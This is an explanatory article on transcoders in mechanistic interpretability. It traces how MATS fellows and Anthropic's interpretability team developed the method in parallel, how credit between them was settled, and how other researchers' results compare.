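# Transcoders: parallel work by MATS fellows and Anthropic's interpretability team

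## Why MLP layers stood in the way of tracing circuits

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate one part of a language model, the MLP layer, in a form that people can follow step by step. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. In early 2024 two groups were working on transcoders: Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, fellows of a research training programme called MATS, with their mentor Neel Nanda; and the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Both groups wanted to trace how a model gets from its input to its answer, and MLP layers were the main obstacle.

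### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model then converts the last vector into a score for every token that might come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described what happens in these layers, in terms that Anthropic's first note on transcoders later extended. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

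A layer has two parts. First comes attention, which consists of several heads. They move information, reading from the stream at one token position and writing to the stream at another. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Leaving out some constants and a rescaling step, an MLP layer that receives the vector x computes

MLP(x) = V σ(Ux)

and adds the result to the stream. The matrix U has one row per neuron, and each row is the direction in the stream that its neuron reads. The function σ then acts on every neuron separately. In the simplest case it is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each column of V is the direction in which one neuron writes its result back. A typical MLP layer has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

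Without σ, researchers could trace a signal through MLP layers by multiplying matrices. Because layers communicate by addition, a researcher can multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one to get a fixed measure of how strongly the second responds to the first one's output, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. They used this kind of algebra to analyze small models of up to two layers and found "induction heads", attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. They had left MLP layers out of those models, partly because MLPs had proved "much harder to get traction on", and they called this omission a major weakness of their work.

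Two years later, in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team acknowledged that the field had still had little success in reverse-engineering the MLP layers of small but real networks. Its example was a network that classifies handwritten digits. Such a network is easy to analyze if it has no hidden layer, because each pixel simply counts for or against each digit. But the team knew of no mechanistic account of how a network with one hidden layer arrives at its classification. The team found the problem harder than it had expected and moved on to language models.

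### Neurons and features

An MLP layer is hard to read neuron by neuron because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Other neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or a curve facing left, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remarked in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if they all did. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, a simple label rarely fits. According to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for some 307,000 of the model's neurons, and these captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%.

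One likely cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. A feature is something like "this text is in Arabic script". The directions overlap, but this does little harm because features are sparse, with only a few out of thousands active at a time. For example, a token is seldom part of both an Arabic sentence and a DNA sequence. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues saw networks learn this arrangement through ordinary training.

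Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, going as far as models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. That rules out superposition, yet the neurons stayed polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its text contains four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, so researchers who want features with a single meaning have to extract them from a trained model.

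### Sparse autoencoders

When Anthropic's team wrote its 2021 framework it had no way to do this, as Chris Olah, who leads much of that work, recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The tool that changed matters was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vector it takes in, which researchers train to reproduce its own input. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x from the language model goes through two steps:

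f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, and b and c are constants learned in training. The vector f has one entry for each feature, which gives the strength of that feature on the current token. The columns of D are the features' directions. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on f, which drives most of its entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

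Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons, and looked most closely at a run with 4,096 features. One team member scored samples from 162 features and neurons for how well a single explanation fitted them, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer could not form a guess. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. A single scorer from inside the team is weak evidence, but features also did better in an automated test. A language model used explanations written by Claude to predict which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

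With this method, the researchers found a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and when the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron is equivalent to this feature. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gives a weight of at least 0.1 to 27 neurons.

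When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the MLP's real activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP brings to its predictions. With the largest SAE, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Anthropic's researchers advised considerable caution in using such percentages to judge how much of the layer the features covered, because they expected a long tail of rare features to account for the last few points. By January 2024, Anthropic had also found interpretable features in an eight-layer model and had preliminary ones from models with billions of parameters.

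### From features to circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, together with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. Earlier circuits used whole attention heads and MLP layers as parts, but these are coarse because the same head or layer plays different roles on different inputs. SAE features could serve as much finer parts, but SAEs did not show how the features were connected. This matters little in a one-layer model, where almost everything after the MLP is linear and a researcher can read a feature's effect on the output from the weights. In a deeper model, a feature's effect also passes through later MLP layers. As Dunefsky (2024) explained in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, an SAE makes it possible to interpret an MLP's output but not how the MLP computed it.

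The formula for the layer shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose an SAE detects some feature of the MLP's output along a direction e. Up to a constant, and before the SAE applies its own ReLU, the strength of that feature is

e·MLP(x) = Σⱼ (e·vⱼ) σ(uⱼ·x)

where the sum runs over all the neurons, and uⱼ and vⱼ are the directions that neuron j reads and writes. If only three or four neurons had a sizeable weight e·vⱼ, a patient researcher could go through them one at a time. But SAE features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each of which brings its own nonlinearity, and this is the problem from which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, start.

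"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" describes two ways to trace circuits through MLP layers without transcoders, neither of them satisfactory. A researcher can follow all the neurons, but the resulting circuit is too large to understand. Or the researcher can skip the neurons and estimate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one on a single prompt, for instance by altering the earlier feature and measuring the change. That estimate may not hold for other prompts. For example, Dunefsky found a feature in GPT-2 that fires on Polish surnames. An estimate may show that this feature mattered for some later feature on one prompt, but it doesn't show whether the feature matters on others.

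For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s + t − 1), where s is the strength of the surname feature and t is the strength of some other feature of the text. When s is 1, the neuron outputs 1 on a prompt where t is 1 and 0 on a prompt where t is 0. Both results are correct, but neither alone describes the neuron. A real MLP layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, each with its own threshold, and the later feature depends on many of them at once.

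A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that takes in the same vector as an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output through a few active features. Its loss is the SAE's loss with one change, which is that the target is the MLP's output and no longer the network's own input:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the f's are again the strengths of its features. Each feature has one input direction, one threshold and one output direction, so the path from an earlier feature to a later one no longer goes through many neurons. Dunefsky compared an SAE to a debugger, which lets a programmer halt a program and read its variables, and a transcoder to a tool that replaces one of the program's subroutines with a version people can understand. The replacement is approximate, so what researchers learn from it holds for the original model only to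 the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### MATS and Anthropic's interpretability team

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs people who are new to AI safety research with experienced mentors and provides office space, housing and research managers. It now calls its participants fellows, but in 2024 it called them scholars. For the winter of 2023–24, it admitted 63 of 429 applicants to its research phase, according to the programme's review by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Nanda, who also co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 framework, took 30 people into a month of remote training, and 10 of them went on to do research with him. The main programme lasted ten weeks, and many participants had only begun to build momentum when it ended. An extension phase ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, and gave 36 of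 its 50 applicants time to turn early results into papers. Dunefsky and Chlenski did their transcoder work across the two phases, and MATS lists them as its fellows on the paper they wrote with Nanda. The programme still has this structure, but according to the page for its *Autumn 2026* round, the extension is now longer, at 6 to 12 months, and Anthropic is among the organisations that supply mentors.

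Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its long papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It also publishes *Circuits Updates*, collections of short research notes that go back at least to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023). Some notes describe work the team expects to publish more fully, and others make minor points it will probably never write up. In January 2024 Anthropic asked readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeats this request. The team's first note on transcoders, "Predicting Future Activations", appeared in the January 2024 issue. It is a few paragraphs long and contains no measurements. Its four authors reported that the method produced interpretable features and made circuit analysis much easier,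 but they could not yet say confidently whether the features were better or worse than those of an ordinary SAE.

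## What the documents show about timing, contact and credit

Anthropic's team wrote about transcoders before the fellows did, and a conversation with one of its members prompted the fellows to work on them. The fellows then ran the first detailed tests of transcoders and worked out a full procedure for tracing circuits with them. Anthropic's team later built on much the same procedure. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reported early experiments with a kind of transcoder that spans several layers, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used it to draw graphs of how a model arrives at an answer.

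| Date | Group | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Fellows | Forum post on "MLP linearization", without transcoders |
| January 2024 | Anthropic | Short note, "Predicting Future Activations" |
| 30 April 2024 | Fellows | Forum post by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda on transcoders and circuits |
| 17 June 2024 | Fellows | First version of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* |
| 25 October 2024 | Anthropic | First results on cross-layer transcoders, from Lindsey and colleagues |
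| Late 2024 | Fellows | Revised paper in November; poster at the NeurIPS 2024 conference |
| 27 March 2025 | Anthropic | Circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues |

Anthropic dated its January note only to the month, so the fellows' first post may have come out before or after it.

### The fellows' sprint

The fellows began with a two-week research sprint in Nanda's part of the MATS programme. Nanda suggested that they study how a model computes an SAE feature from earlier layers, and he and another researcher, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, advised them. Because many neurons contribute to each feature, Dunefsky simplified the problem by treating the MLP layer as linear around a single prompt, a method the fellows called MLP linearization.

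If an SAE feature reads the layer's output along a direction e, then its gradient with respect to the layer's input x is

g(x) = Σⱼ (e·vⱼ) σ′(uⱼ·x) uⱼ

where uⱼ and vⱼ are again the directions that neuron j reads and writes, and σ′ is the slope of σ. The result is a single direction in the residual stream. The fellows took the dot product of this direction with the output of each earlier component to estimate how much that component had added to the feature. They also took its dot product with the vector of every token in the model's vocabulary. This second step, which they called de-embedding, gives a list of the tokens that should raise the feature most.

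The method's weak point is that the slope depends on the prompt. A ReLU's slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for a neuron that is off, so g changes whenever a new prompt switches some neurons on or off. The fellows' models used a smooth function similar to the ReLU, which has the same problem. The neuron in the earlier example computes ReLU(s + t − 1). Linearization gives a connection from the surname feature s at a prompt where s and t are both 1, but none at a prompt where both are 0.

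The fellows tried the method on five features in models with one or two layers. It sometimes showed them things they would otherwise have missed. One feature seemed to respond only to a bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in computer code, until its de-embedding pointed to a Hindi letter that also activated it. Another feature fires on the "'t" in words such as "doesn't". Linearization suggested that attention played no part in this, but the fellows found evidence that it did with a more reliable test, in which they replaced the attention output with output from other prompts.

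The direction g was also much more consistent across prompts where the feature was strong. For one feature in the two-layer model, the fellows computed g on 48 examples and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the strongest activations and 0.31 among the other 24. When they traced this feature back to SAE features in the previous layer, so many contributed that the result was hard to interpret.

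The fellows concluded that linearization was useful but limited. They hoped to spend the rest of the programme finding out where it worked and failed.

### Anthropic's note

"Predicting Future Activations" came from Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. Where an SAE reproduces the activations it takes in, they proposed a network that takes in the activations at one place and predicts those at a later place, and so approximates part of the model's computation. Anthropic's team had been experimenting with three versions:

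1. The network takes in the values that reach the MLP's neurons before the nonlinearity, and predicts the values that come out after it.
2. The network takes in the residual stream before the MLP layer, and predicts the layer's final output.
3. The network takes in the residual stream before the attention heads, and predicts what they add to the stream.

The second version is what researchers now usually mean by a transcoder. For the third, the team used a wide attention block and pushed it towards sparse activity, but they had barely begun and were unsure how best to make it sparse. The interpretable features the team reported came from the first two versions.

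The team thought the main advantage was in circuit analysis. A feature of the second kind reads from the residual stream and writes to it, with only the feature's own nonlinearity in between. Researchers can therefore compute virtual weights between the feature and the components before and after it, as in the 2021 framework. This would extend the framework's algebra to circuits that pass through MLP layers.

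The note contains no measurements, no example of a feature and no worked circuit, and the team did not name the model it used. The note is good evidence that Anthropic had trained transcoders by January 2024 and had seen what they might be good for, but other researchers could not judge from it how well the transcoders worked.

The team also did not ask anyone else to take the idea further. The same issue of *Circuits Updates* listed open problems that Anthropic hoped outside researchers would pursue, including some about attention and toy models, but none about transcoders.

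### How the fellows came to transcoders

By the end of April the fellows had changed course. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda released transcoders for all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small, along with their code, a comparison with SAEs and a method for tracing circuits. They claimed credit for these but not for the idea of transcoders, which they said Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, and Templeton's group had already discussed. They didn't claim the name "transcoder" either, which they had heard through the "MATS grapevine" without knowing where it came from. Marks's term was "input-output SAEs".

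The three also set out who had done what. Dunefsky worked out the mathematics of the circuit method, wrote the code and ran the experiments and case studies. Chlenski trained the twelve transcoders, searched for good training settings and joined discussions of the method. Nanda supervised the project and had the initial idea of using transcoders to reverse-engineer features. They thanked four people for helpful discussions, including Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic. Batson had written the January note with three others, and Henighan had written the 2021 framework with Nanda and others.

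Seven weeks later, in the June version of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the fellows were more specific about Batson's part, thanking him for "a discussion that inspired us to investigate transcoders in the first place". This is the most direct evidence of how the project began. They did not date the conversation, but in January they still meant to continue with linearization, so the conversation probably changed their plans between then and April.

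The credits to Batson and Nanda are compatible. Batson may have interested the group in transcoders, and Nanda may have seen that they suited the problem the fellows were already working on. But it is hard to say exactly what Nanda's idea added, because Anthropic's team had already said in its January note that the main benefit of transcoders was easier circuit analysis.

Transcoders suited the fellows' problem. In linearization, researchers use the direction g(x) to see what a feature responds to, but they have to compute it again for each prompt. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector that serves the same purpose and is the same for every prompt. The fellows could therefore keep much of what they had developed in the sprint. They continued to use de-embeddings, and Dunefsky and the others referred to their own earlier work for how they handled attention heads.

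They also became more critical of linearization. In January they had called it "largely input-independent", on the grounds that g was similar across prompts that strongly activated a feature. In June they listed it among methods that could describe connections between features only for a given input. The fellows therefore had a problem and several tools from the sprint, but no solution, before they turned to transcoders.

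The fellows also changed how they described the earlier work. In April they wrote that others had "discussed" the idea. In June they wrote that it had been "proposed, but not explored", and cited both Anthropic's note and a 2023 code repository by Max Li, Marks and Aaron Mueller. The June wording is not quite fair to Anthropic, because Templeton's group had trained such networks, looked at their features and found them interpretable. It had not published any measurements or traced a circuit, which the fellows went on to do.

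The June paper uses the phrase "concurrent work" for a paper by Ge and co-authors, who had also applied transcoders to circuits. It describes Anthropic's note as one of two places where researchers had "originally proposed" transcoders. In the November revision, the fellows changed this to "previously proposed", which leaves open whether anyone had the idea earlier. They also removed the comparison with Ge's paper from the section on related work, but kept the phrase "proposed, but not explored" and the thanks to Batson. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* appeared under that title at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

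### Anthropic's credit to the fellows

Anthropic's team did not use the word "transcoder" in its January note. By October, Lindsey and colleagues were using it as an established term, and they introduced "crosscoders" as a variant of SAEs or transcoders. They thanked Nanda and others outside the company for helpful remarks. Dunefsky and Chlenski do not appear in the acknowledgements.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues gave the fellows much more explicit credit. They wrote that the core logic for building their graphs is "essentially the same as that of Dunefsky et al.", with an extension for cross-layer transcoders. They also named the fellows' paper and Ge's as the work most similar to their own, because both used transcoders to compute graphs for single prompts and studied connections that hold for all prompts. The four people who had described the idea at Anthropic in the January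 note all co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, and Batson is its corresponding author.

Ameisen and colleagues give slightly too little credit for error nodes, which stand for the part of a model's computation that the transcoders fail to capture. They list the use of these nodes as a difference between their work and that of the fellows and Ge, but Dunefsky and the others had already described adding them in April 2024, in an appendix to their post. They had taken the idea from a paper by Marks and co-authors.

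Anthropic's team also traced its approach to its own earlier work. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the 2021 framework had discussed how to extend its analysis to MLP layers, and that they were now using essentially that approach. Nanda co-wrote the framework, so this earlier work did not come only from Anthropic's present team.

Contact between the two circles continued up to publication. Ameisen and colleagues thanked 35 people for reviewing an early version of their manuscript, including Nanda, Marks, Rajamanoharan (who had advised the fellows during their sprint), Arthur Conmy (whom the fellows had thanked in April 2024) and Andy Arditi (who had commented on the fellows' June paper). Neither Dunefsky nor Chlenski is on the list.

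### Parallel work or a follow-up?

This history can be read as two groups that knew each other working on the same idea in parallel, or as the fellows following up a suggestion that Anthropic's team had published.

Much of the record supports the first reading. Anthropic's team was running its own experiments before the fellows started on transcoders, and later developed its own version. The fellows were already trying to trace circuits through MLP layers with their own methods. They also had their own resources, with computing power for their paper from Yale University and funding from AI Safety Support, the Long-Term Future Fund and the US National Science Foundation. Others were interested in the idea at the time too. One reader of the April post replied that their group had been planning to train networks of this kind that same week.

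The fellows' own testimony supports the second reading. They cited Anthropic's note in both the post and the paper, and said they would not have started on transcoders when they did without the conversation with Batson. Researchers have little reason to exaggerate what they owe to someone else, so this testimony is hard to dismiss. In the note, Anthropic's team reported on work in progress, so "suggestion" is not quite the right word for it. The fellows named the conversation as their inspiration, and it may have mattered more to them than anything they read.

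The fellows took up transcoders as a follow-up to Anthropic's work, but what they did with them was largely their own. "Concurrent" is a fair description if it means only that both groups were interested in transcoders in early 2024. "Independent" is wrong for both the fellows' work and Anthropic's later work. The fellows named a member of Anthropic's team as their inspiration, and Ameisen and colleagues presented their graph method as an extension of the fellows' method and had Nanda review the manuscript.

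Neither group has the earliest claim to the idea, because the repository by Li, Marks and Mueller dates from 2023. Of the two groups, Anthropic's was the first to describe transcoders publicly. The dates do not show who first thought of them, since researchers may try an idea for months before writing about it.

The fellows did the first detailed evaluation. In April they compared transcoders with SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, and by June they had extended the comparison to two larger models. Outside researchers have since divided the credit the same way, naming Li's and Templeton's groups as the first to propose transcoders and Dunefsky's as the first to evaluate them rigorously.

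Credit for the circuit method is harder to assign because the method developed in stages. The algebra came from the 2021 framework. In its January note, Anthropic's team explained why transcoders would let researchers apply that algebra to MLP layers, but not how to get from there to a circuit. The fellows provided a formula for one feature's contribution to another, a procedure for finding the most important paths, and worked examples. In April they said they were the first to use transcoders for circuit analysis "in this way". In June, when Ge's paper was also out, they claimed more narrowly that, to their knowledge, no other method for tracing circuits through MLP layers cleanly separated what holds for every prompt from what depends on the particular prompt.

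## Other researchers who tried the same idea in 2023 and 2024

Besides the MATS fellows and Anthropic's team, at least four individuals or groups trained a wide, sparse network to imitate an MLP layer in 2023 and 2024. They used names such as "MLP stretchers", "sparse MLPs" and "skip SAEs". Several started from code or methods for the SAEs that Anthropic had described in 2023, which need only a small change to produce a transcoder. The researchers disagreed about how well the method worked.

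### An option in a code library

In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure* (2023), Marks and Mueller released SAEs for all six MLP layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model, along with their training code. The code had an experimental option for "MLP stretchers", an idea they credited to Max Li. They reasoned that each feature might have its own neuron in a large enough model, so a wider copy of an MLP layer might separate features that share neurons in the original.

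They reported that the stretchers "seemed decent" but said they had decided not to take the idea further. They needed SAEs for another project, and ordinary ones were good enough to start with. Their post gave detailed statistics for the SAEs but none for the stretchers. It was out by 21 December 2023, when another forum post linked to it.

Another researcher, also working with Pythia-70m in December 2023, tried to learn the links between features directly. This researcher had one set of SAE features for the residual stream before each MLP layer and another for the layer's output, and trained a matrix W to predict the second set from the first:

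f(after) ≈ W f(before)

In layer 1, this worked about as well as a small neural network for 78% of the features, and in layers 2 to 5 for 96% to 99%. With a penalty that pushed most entries of W to zero, some of the links were easy to read. One output feature was roughly

0.26 × "former" + 0.23 × "old" + 0.10 × "young"

where each word stands for the feature that responds to it.

The percentages probably overstate how close MLP layers are to linear. The researcher admitted that the cut-off for "about as well" was somewhat arbitrary, and a feature that is off on nearly every token has a small average error under any method. The weights also show only which earlier features predict a later one, and the MLP layer may compute it in some other way. For the remaining features, the researcher tried putting a sparse hidden layer between the two sets of features, which is close to a transcoder. Its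 units were not much easier to interpret than those of a hidden layer without the sparsity penalty.

### Chalnev's negative result

In January 2024, Slava Chalnev's *Sparse MLP Distillation* tested the idea in much more detail and concluded that it was worse than an SAE. Chalnev trained a "student" network to copy the second MLP layer of a two-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The student had 16,384 neurons, four times as many as the original layer, and an L1 penalty on their activity. Chalnev reasoned that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour probably use the same features, while an SAE may also learn patterns unrelated to what the layer computes.

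About 29% of the student's neurons wrote in nearly the same direction as a neuron in the original layer. Chalnev called these "neuron simulators". Since the student was four times as wide as the original layer, there was roughly one simulator for every original neuron. The student had largely copied the original layer and used its remaining neurons for sparse features. The simulators fired much more often than the sparse features and were no easier to interpret than the original neurons.

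The simulators' encoder vectors matched those of the original neurons much less well than their decoder vectors did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15. Yet the one simulator whose activity Chalnev plotted followed its neuron almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. In a toy test with a single neuron, the student also learned the decoder vector quickly and the encoder vector slowly or not at all. These results call for caution in circuit tracing, which relies on encoder vectors to show what a feature responds to.

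Chalnev compared the student with an SAE of the same width that two other researchers had trained on the same model. Even with the lightest penalty, the student's reconstruction error was 3.30, against 1.08 for the SAE, and most of the student's accuracy came from the simulators. A heavier penalty shifted some of the reconstruction to the sparse features, but only up to a point, after which more and more neurons stopped firing altogether. Every increase in the penalty also raised the total error.

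Chalnev also inspected the first 50 neurons of each network and scored each from 0 to 4 on how well a clear rule explained the text that activated it most. The SAE's features averaged 3.18, the student's sparse features 2.83 and the simulators 1.15. The difference between the SAE and the student is small for one person's ratings of so few neurons, so the reconstruction error is the stronger evidence against the student.

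Chalnev also had a more general objection, that a feature may be spread over neurons in several consecutive MLP layers, so a copy of one layer could miss it. An SAE trained on the residual stream should still find such a feature, because the feature has to appear there as a direction before later layers can use it. Chalnev saw no comparable way to find it by copying MLP layers. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues used a year later address part of this problem, because each of their features can write to many layers.

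### The case for a heavier penalty

A researcher who had already trained similar networks replied to Chalnev's post, saying they thought the penalty was too light. They had used a four-layer TinyStories model, with 20,000 neurons in each sparse MLP, and set the penalty to 2ˢ for different values of S. They roughly estimated that Chalnev's main setting corresponded to S = 2. The simulators were clearly present at low values of S, except in the first layer, but had almost disappeared at S = 6, a penalty about 16 times as heavy as Chalnev's. Nearly all the neurons that still fired at S = 5 or 6 seemed interpretable.

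To measure accuracy, the researcher replaced one MLP layer at a time and looked at the loss of the whole model, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The share of the loss that a sparse MLP recovers is

1 − (loss with sparse MLP − original loss) / (loss without the layer − original loss)

The original loss was 1.13, and at S = 6 the results were as follows.

| Layer | Loss without the MLP layer | Loss with the sparse MLP | Share recovered |
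|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 86% |

So a sparse copy can keep most of what an MLP layer contributes. The researcher compared these figures with the 79% Anthropic had reported for an SAE in its one-layer model, but noted that the set-ups were very different. Without an SAE trained on the same four-layer model, the figures don't show which method is better. The researcher also suspected that neurons in TinyStories models might be unusually easy to interpret.

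### Why Chalnev and the fellows disagreed

By the end of April, the fellows had found that transcoders did about as well as SAEs on GPT-2 small. One likely reason their result differed from Chalnev's is that they measured accuracy differently. Chalnev used reconstruction error, which counts a mistake in the layer's output even if it has no effect on the model's predictions. In both their earlier post and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the fellows replaced the layer with the transcoder and measured the model's loss.

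Reconstruction error and the share of loss recovered can rank the same two networks differently. In the discussion below Marks and Mueller's post, one researcher took an SAE that had too many active features and removed the 2,041 that fired most often, which made it about as sparse as a second SAE. The pruned SAE had a larger reconstruction error than the second one but recovered slightly more of the loss (77.9% versus 76.5%).

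The choice of measure also affects the choice of penalty. In Chalnev's experiment, reconstruction error rose with the penalty, so light penalties looked best by that measure, but simulators are most common with light penalties. The researcher who replied to Chalnev judged heavy penalties by the model's loss and found the results acceptable.

Neither comparison with SAEs was quite even. Chalnev used an SAE that other people had trained with a different kind of sparsity penalty. The fellows trained both kinds of network themselves at the same learning rate, but they had tuned that rate on transcoders, which may have given transcoders a small advantage.

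But differences in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also used reconstruction error in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* and got a better result than Chalnev. Their transcoders for GPT-2 small beat SAEs trained on the MLP output in both reconstruction and sparsity in 8 of the model's 12 layers. This surprised them, because a transcoder has to imitate the layer's computation as well as find a sparse description of its output. Their transcoders had 24,576 features, about eight times the number of neurons in the layer, while Chalnev's student was four times as wide as the original. Chalnev had wondered whether a larger student would do better.

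Nobody varied the model, width, penalty and SAE one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But other researchers got two more favourable results, so Chalnev's finding probably reflects the particular set-up more than a general weakness of transcoders.

Chalnev wanted interpretable features, which SAEs already provide, so the student was only worth using if it beat the SAE. The fellows wanted to trace circuits through MLP layers, so it was enough for them that transcoders did about as well as SAEs.

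### Circuits from Fudan University

Ge and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, came closest to what the fellows did. The first version of their paper is dated 22 May 2024, three weeks after the fellows' post and almost four weeks before the fellows' paper. They called their networks "skip SAEs" and described them as "predicting future activations". The second phrase is also the title of Anthropic's January note, so Ge and colleagues may have read it. In a later version, for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, they called the networks "transcoders".

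Ge and colleagues wanted to turn GPT-2's computation on a given prompt into a graph of features with purely linear links. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and an SAE for the output of each attention layer. Then they held the attention patterns fixed and ignored every feature that was inactive on the prompt. The remaining computation is linear, because each active feature's strength is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. They contrasted this with earlier work by Marks and co-authors, who had traced circuits through ordinary SAEs and had to approximate the nonlinear steps. Marks had by then already tried transcoders, which make this approximation unnecessary.

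The full graph is too large to read, so the Fudan researchers prune it with a method they call hierarchical attribution. A feature's attribution is its strength multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The usual method computes all the attributions and then removes features below some threshold. Hierarchical attribution works backwards from the output and removes each feature with low attribution immediately, before any credit passes through it to earlier features.

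For example, suppose two early features affect the output only through one later feature, and contribute +5 and −4.9. The later feature's attribution is 0.1, so both methods remove it. But the usual method keeps the early feature that contributed +5, even though its only route to the output is gone. Across 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, Ge and colleagues found that their method consistently recovered more of the model's output than the usual method did with a graph of the same size.

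Those prompts came from a standard test in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". GPT-2 can predict "Mary" whichever name comes first. Earlier studies had described one circuit of attention heads for both orders. Ge and colleagues found the same heads at work in both cases, but with different features. If Mary comes second, the model uses a feature for a person or thing mentioned after "and". If Mary comes first, it uses one for the likely main topic of the text. The researchers called this illustration non-rigorous, and they compared only two prompts in detail. The example still shows how features can reveal a difference that a circuit made of whole attention heads would miss.

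The paper's main limitation is that its circuits describe particular prompts. Ge and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that their analysis might not generalize. Ameisen and colleagues credited both Ge's group and the fellows with studying connections that hold for every prompt, but that description fits the fellows' work better. Ge's group also removed the error terms from their graphs before looking for circuits, while Anthropic's team later kept them.

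### Extending the idea to attention

In the discussion of the fellows' April post, a member of the group that had planned to train sparse MLPs that week asked about two extensions. One was to train transcoders for several layers together, with a penalty to keep the connections between them sparse. Dunefsky had tried something similar, penalizing the connections between a transcoder's features and the features of an SAE on the layer's output. He put the idea aside because the transcoder's features were often polysemantic and the connections looked strange.

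The other suggestion was to do the same for attention layers, which fellows from an earlier round of MATS had already started on. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey studied cases where several attention heads share a task, so that looking at one head alone is misleading. They trained a toy model with one layer and four heads to learn five patterns. In each pattern, an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. The model spread one of the patterns over all four heads.

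The three then trained a new block with eight heads to reproduce the original block's output. Adjustable gates controlled which heads could move information between any two positions, and a penalty discouraged several heads from doing so at once. In the new block, each pattern depended on a single head. This resembles the attention experiments in Anthropic's January note. Mathwin and colleagues had not yet tried their method outside toy models and had done little to check whether the new block worked the same way as the original.

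One of the three also told the fellows that the word "transcoder" had been used earlier for something similar but substantially different. Problems with that earlier version had helped to interest that person's group in the kind of network the fellows trained. The fellows' name for their networks may have come from this earlier use.

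## How a transcoder separates fixed connections from the prompt

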